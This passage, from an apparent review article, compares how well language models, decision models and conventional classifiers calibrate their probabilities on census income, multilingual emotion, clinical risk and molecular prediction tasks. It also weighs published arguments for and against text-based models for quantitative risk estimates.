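|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, pretrained only | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
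| GPT-4o mini, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The language models were good at ranking people by how likely they were to earn more than $50,000, but the probabilities they gave were poor. About 37% of the people earned more than that, so always forecasting 37% would give a Brier score of 0.23. In the multiple-choice version, five of the nine instruction-tuned models had a worse score than this, although most of them ranked people better than logistic regression did.

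The two kinds of language model erred in opposite directions. Pretrained models put nearly everyone close to 50%, overstating the uncertainty. The averaging may contribute to this, since a model that favors option A regardless of its content averages out to exactly 50%. Instruction-tuned models put many people near 0% or 100%. On average, Llama 3 70B was 7 percentage points underconfident before instruction tuning and 22 points overconfident after it. When the team gave Mixtral 8x7B only two characteristics per person, both versions became less confident, as they should with less information, but the instruction-tuned version's scores remained far more polarized.

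Asking for a numerical probability improved the calibration of eight of the nine instruction-tuned models on the income task but usually reduced their discrimination slightly. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, and its Brier score of 0.16 was better than logistic regression's, although GPT-4o mini was given no training examples.

At least one language model was well calibrated on each of the five tasks, but it was a different model each time. With 17 models and two kinds of prompt, a few are likely to come close to the right frequencies, and a user can't tell which ones without known outcomes. A model that is well calibrated overall can also be wrong about particular groups. In the multiple-choice version, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 17 points lower than those of Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income, so its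 calibration would change if the mix of people changed. XGBoost had an ECE of 0.00, but its training and test data came from the same survey in the same year, so its calibration could be worse on other data.

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) repeated the multiple-choice test on 31 datasets from medicine, finance, transport and other fields. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B. On many datasets, a model's probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low, rather than too extreme at both ends. The probabilities seem to have reflected which characteristics mattered but not how common the outcome was.

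### Emotions in five languages

A specialist model used outside its domain can be worse calibrated than a general model. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that labelled social-media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten datasets in five languages. Three of the systems were decision models, which take a question with a closed list of answers and return a probability for each answer. OpenAI Decisions runs on the language model GPT-6 Luna, and Strands Decider 2B is built on a small open language model. The third is Jev, whose developer has not disclosed its design. None of the three had been trained on the study's data.

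The specialists were two encoders, language models that classify text instead of writing it. The team fine-tuned them on one dataset at a time and tested them on that dataset and the others. The table shows ECE averaged over the test sets. For the last column, the team divided each system's pre-softmax scores by a calibration temperature, a single number fitted on labelled texts from the dataset being tested.

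| System | Training on the study's data | ECE | Brier score | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev | None | 0.098 | 0.286 | 0.047 |
| OpenAI Decisions | None | 0.090 | 0.280 | 0.041 |
| Strands Decider 2B | None | 0.088 | 0.301 | 0.037 |
| Encoder tabularisai | Same dataset | 0.129 | 0.305 | 0.047 |
| Encoder XLM-EMO | Same dataset | 0.134 | 0.308 | 0.052 |
| Encoder tabularisai | Another dataset | 0.226 | 0.527 | 0.059 |
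| Encoder XLM-EMO | Another dataset | 0.195 | 0.443 | 0.059 |

The encoders were already overconfident on the dataset they had trained on, and correcting this required a temperature of about 2.8. With two labels whose scores differ by 3, that lowers the higher probability from 95% to 74%. After this correction, the encoders were as well calibrated on their own datasets as the decision models. But a user in a new domain usually has no labelled texts from it to fit a temperature on. When the team fitted the temperature on an encoder's own dataset and applied it to the others, ECE fell only to 0.10–0.12, still higher than that of the uncorrected decision models.

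This is good evidence against a simple ranking that puts specialists first. It is weaker evidence that decision models withstand a shift, because the test moved only the encoders away from their training data. The decision models' training data are not public and may have included some of the texts. The datasets also follow different labelling rules, so the relation between text and label changed along with the texts. On GoEmotions, which counts many positive feelings as joy, the encoders trained on it classified the texts much better than Jev and OpenAI Decisions.

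The ordinary language model Qwen3.5-4B had an ECE of 0.074 when the team read its probabilities for the four labels directly. This was lower than the ECE of any decision model before correction, so the decision models' special format doesn't explain their calibration.

### Clinical risk

Untrained language models estimate clinical risk poorly, but much of their error is easy to correct. *MedJev* (2026) tests a medical decision model on ten benchmarks. The model's average predicted risk of death in hospital was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. This gap of 0.286 equals the model's ECE, so the predicted risks must have been too high across nearly the whole range. The general model Qwen3.5-9B had an ECE of 0.426. Recalibration on known outcomes lowered MedJev's ECE to 0.007 without changing its AUROC, but corrections fitted on one benchmark did not reliably help on another.

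*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* reports a similar result for sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia. The language models' raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and had very poor Brier scores. After correction, their scores were comparable to those of the best conventional algorithms, which were not corrected. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, language models and a trained model received the same data on intensive-care patients with brain haemorrhages, and the language models' outputs varied substantially with the prompt.

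Training on outcomes can improve how well a model ranks patients by risk, as well as its calibration. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) describes tEHR-Mistral, a text-pretrained language model further trained on hospital records. It had the highest AUROC on all four tasks, and its ECE was 0.006 for readmission to intensive care and 0.005 for readmission to hospital. Other models were better calibrated on some measures, especially for mortality. The general model Mistral-7B, without such training, had AUROCs of only 0.53–0.63.

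*TRIAGE* (2026) reports a language model's calibration after each of two training stages. After the model learned to imitate worked examples, its average ECE was 0.180 across five datasets of medical measurements. Reinforcement learning then reduced this to 0.038. The final model's average AUROC was 87.3%, slightly higher than the best specialist's 87.0%.

Researchers disagree on how language models compare with specialist models at clinical prediction. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, favour locally trained models, while *ClinicRealm* disputes the assumption that language models do worse, based on tests that include newer reasoning models. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* supports combining the two approaches by training a language model on hospital data. Its small model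 was well calibrated on five tasks and outperformed much larger general models. The model's predictions also carried over to another health system, although this doesn't show that its calibration did.

Conventional clinical models can lose their calibration when used at another hospital. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tests models that predict deaths in intensive care. After recalibration, the main model had an ECE of 0.010–0.015 on three test sets from its original database, MIMIC-IV. On eICU-CRD, a database from other hospitals, its calibration slope was 0.72, meaning that differences in log-odds between patients were 72% as large as the model predicted. Gradient-boosted trees had a better slope, 0.84, but overestimated risk more.

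*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a stress test, not a formal validation, of five kidney-disease classifiers on patients from MIMIC-IV. The best versions of the classifiers had ECEs of at most 0.022 on their original data. On the MIMIC-IV patients, their ECEs rose by 0.67 to 0.75, and their AUROCs were close to chance. Since the classifiers lost nearly all discrimination, the new problem was probably quite unlike the one they had learned. Their low ECEs on the original data did not indicate that they would fail on the new patients.

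### Molecules and time series

Language models do better when they can learn from examples in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent language models between 30 and 1,000 molecules with measured values. The models then predicted the values of 150 other molecules and stated a standard deviation for each prediction. The team also trained eight conventional methods on the same examples. These included deep ensembles and TabPFN, a network for small tables that had previously been trained only on artificial data.

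With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a smaller error than every conventional method on all the datasets. For lipophilicity, or how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, its typical error was 0.60, compared with 1.17 for TabPFN. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

The language models' stated uncertainty tracked their errors about as well as the conventional methods' uncertainty did. Its rank correlation with error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. On one of the two drug-potency datasets, however, TabPFN's uncertainty was more useful for selecting reliable predictions. Keeping only the most certain half of the predictions lowered TabPFN's error by 33–51% when it had at least 60 examples, compared with medians of 16–32% for the language models. Busch and colleagues did not test whether the stated standard deviations matched the size of the actual errors, so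 the study covers discrimination but not calibration. They also divided the molecules at random, so the study included no deliberate shift between training and test data.

Language models also forecast numbers well when they have relevant text. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), three language models had a better CRPS than three specialist time-series models, based on ten sampled forecasts each. But the language models received text about the circumstances behind the data, while the specialists received only numbers, so the result mostly shows the value of that text. The intervals language models give for their estimates are often too narrow, as the title of *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) indicates.

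### The argument that text is the wrong basis

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* makes a general case against language models for decisions about risk. Its three authors, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, are all affiliated with Duo Dimensio, a company that develops an alternative trained on numerical records. They start from the fact that a description usually leaves out part of the record it describes, and no model can recover what the description left out. If a question has $m$ possible answers and the description leaves $\eta$ bits of uncertainty about the right one, they show that any model's chance of error is at least

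$$\frac{\eta - 1}{\log_2(m - 1)}.$$

With 1,025 possible answers and 6 bits of remaining uncertainty, every model is wrong at least (6 − 1)/10 = 50% of the time, however large it is.

The bound is correct but has little bearing on calibration. It limits how often a model can be right, but a model with little information can still report its uncertainty accurately, as the climatological forecast does. The bound is also uninformative for yes/no questions, because these leave at most 1 bit of uncertainty and the numerator is never positive. In the census study, the sentences contained the same ten characteristics that XGBoost used, so missing information about the individual can't explain why GPT-4o mini had an ECE of 0.24 and XGBoost 0.00.

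Vandeventer and colleagues say that even when a language model sees the full record, it interprets the numbers with habits it learned from prose. The results without training on outcomes fit this explanation well. Prose contains little information about what share of patients die in a particular hospital, and MedJev overestimated that share twelvefold.

But they also say that further training on a domain's data doesn't solve the problem, and the comparisons contradict this. tEHR-Mistral began as a text model and reached an ECE of 0.005 after training on hospital records. Their other objections to such models, that the output is sampled and that nobody can trace it to particular records, concern reproducibility and auditing more than calibration.

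Training on numerical records doesn't guarantee calibration either. The model of deaths in intensive care had an ECE of 0.17–0.19 before correction because its developers had balanced deaths and survivals in training, which made deaths look more common than they were. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested models such as TabPFN, which are pretrained on tables instead of text, and reached the conclusion in its title using simulations in which the true risks were known.

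The company calibrates its system with held-out data and conformal prediction, the same external corrections that the paper counts as a weakness of language models. Standard conformal intervals can lose coverage when the data shift, as they did in the aircraft-wing test, although the paper says that conformal intervals respond by "widening rather than silently losing coverage".

Dixon takes a more convincing middle position in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026). He shows that correcting a language model's phrase probabilities on reference cases can recover the real probabilities, but only if different real probabilities produce different outputs. If patients with risks of 5% and 40% lead to the same output, no correction can separate them, however many reference cases there are. Even if the outputs differ, a correction may amplify small errors, so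 Dixon derives bounds on the amplification. His method recommends review, recalibration or no answer when reliable recovery isn't possible.

### The argument from broad training

The opposite argument is that fewer inputs are unfamiliar to a model trained on text about nearly everything, and that such a model can output a warning in words when a question is outside its knowledge. In chemistry, Busch and colleagues expect the performance of conventional methods to drop more than that of language models if the test molecules come from chemical families missing from the examples. Their reason is that language models have prior knowledge of many such families, but they did not test this.

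The emotion study supports the first claim most directly. After training on one narrow dataset, XLM-EMO even classified texts from other datasets slightly worse than before. The molecule results also fit, because the language models' large advantage with 30 examples probably came from prior knowledge. But broad training doesn't make every kind of data familiar. In *TRIAGE*, GPT-5.1 did far worse than specialists on medical measurements. On one collection, its area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model finds rare cases, was 47 points lower than that of the specialist GRU-D.

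There is less support for the claim that language models can predict how well they will perform. Ren and colleagues described each prediction task to the models and asked them to estimate their performance, either as a rating or as an AUROC. These estimates were comparatively unreliable. The models' predictions on unlabelled cases were more informative, because a model that gives nearly the same risk to everyone often does badly. A user can check for this without knowing any outcomes. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may estimate their performance better.

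*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) gives a more extreme example from clinical data. A language model stated 93.7% confidence for every patient and was right about 68.3% of them, so its stated confidence did not show which patients it had misjudged. A separate XGBoost model predicted the errors with an AUROC of 0.71 by comparing the characteristics that the language model relied on with those that a trained model used.

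Busch and colleagues could partly check whether a model's stated confidence reflects what it has memorized, because their fourth dataset, on how well molecules dissolve in water, was public and most of the language models had memorized some of its values. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stated smaller standard deviations for molecules whose values at least one of the models could recall, but the adjustment was too small. Its typical error was 0.42 times the stated standard deviation for those molecules and 1.27 times for molecules that no model could recall, while a calibrated model's ratio would be about 1 for both groups. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was therefore underconfident about values it had probably seen and overconfident about those it had to work out.
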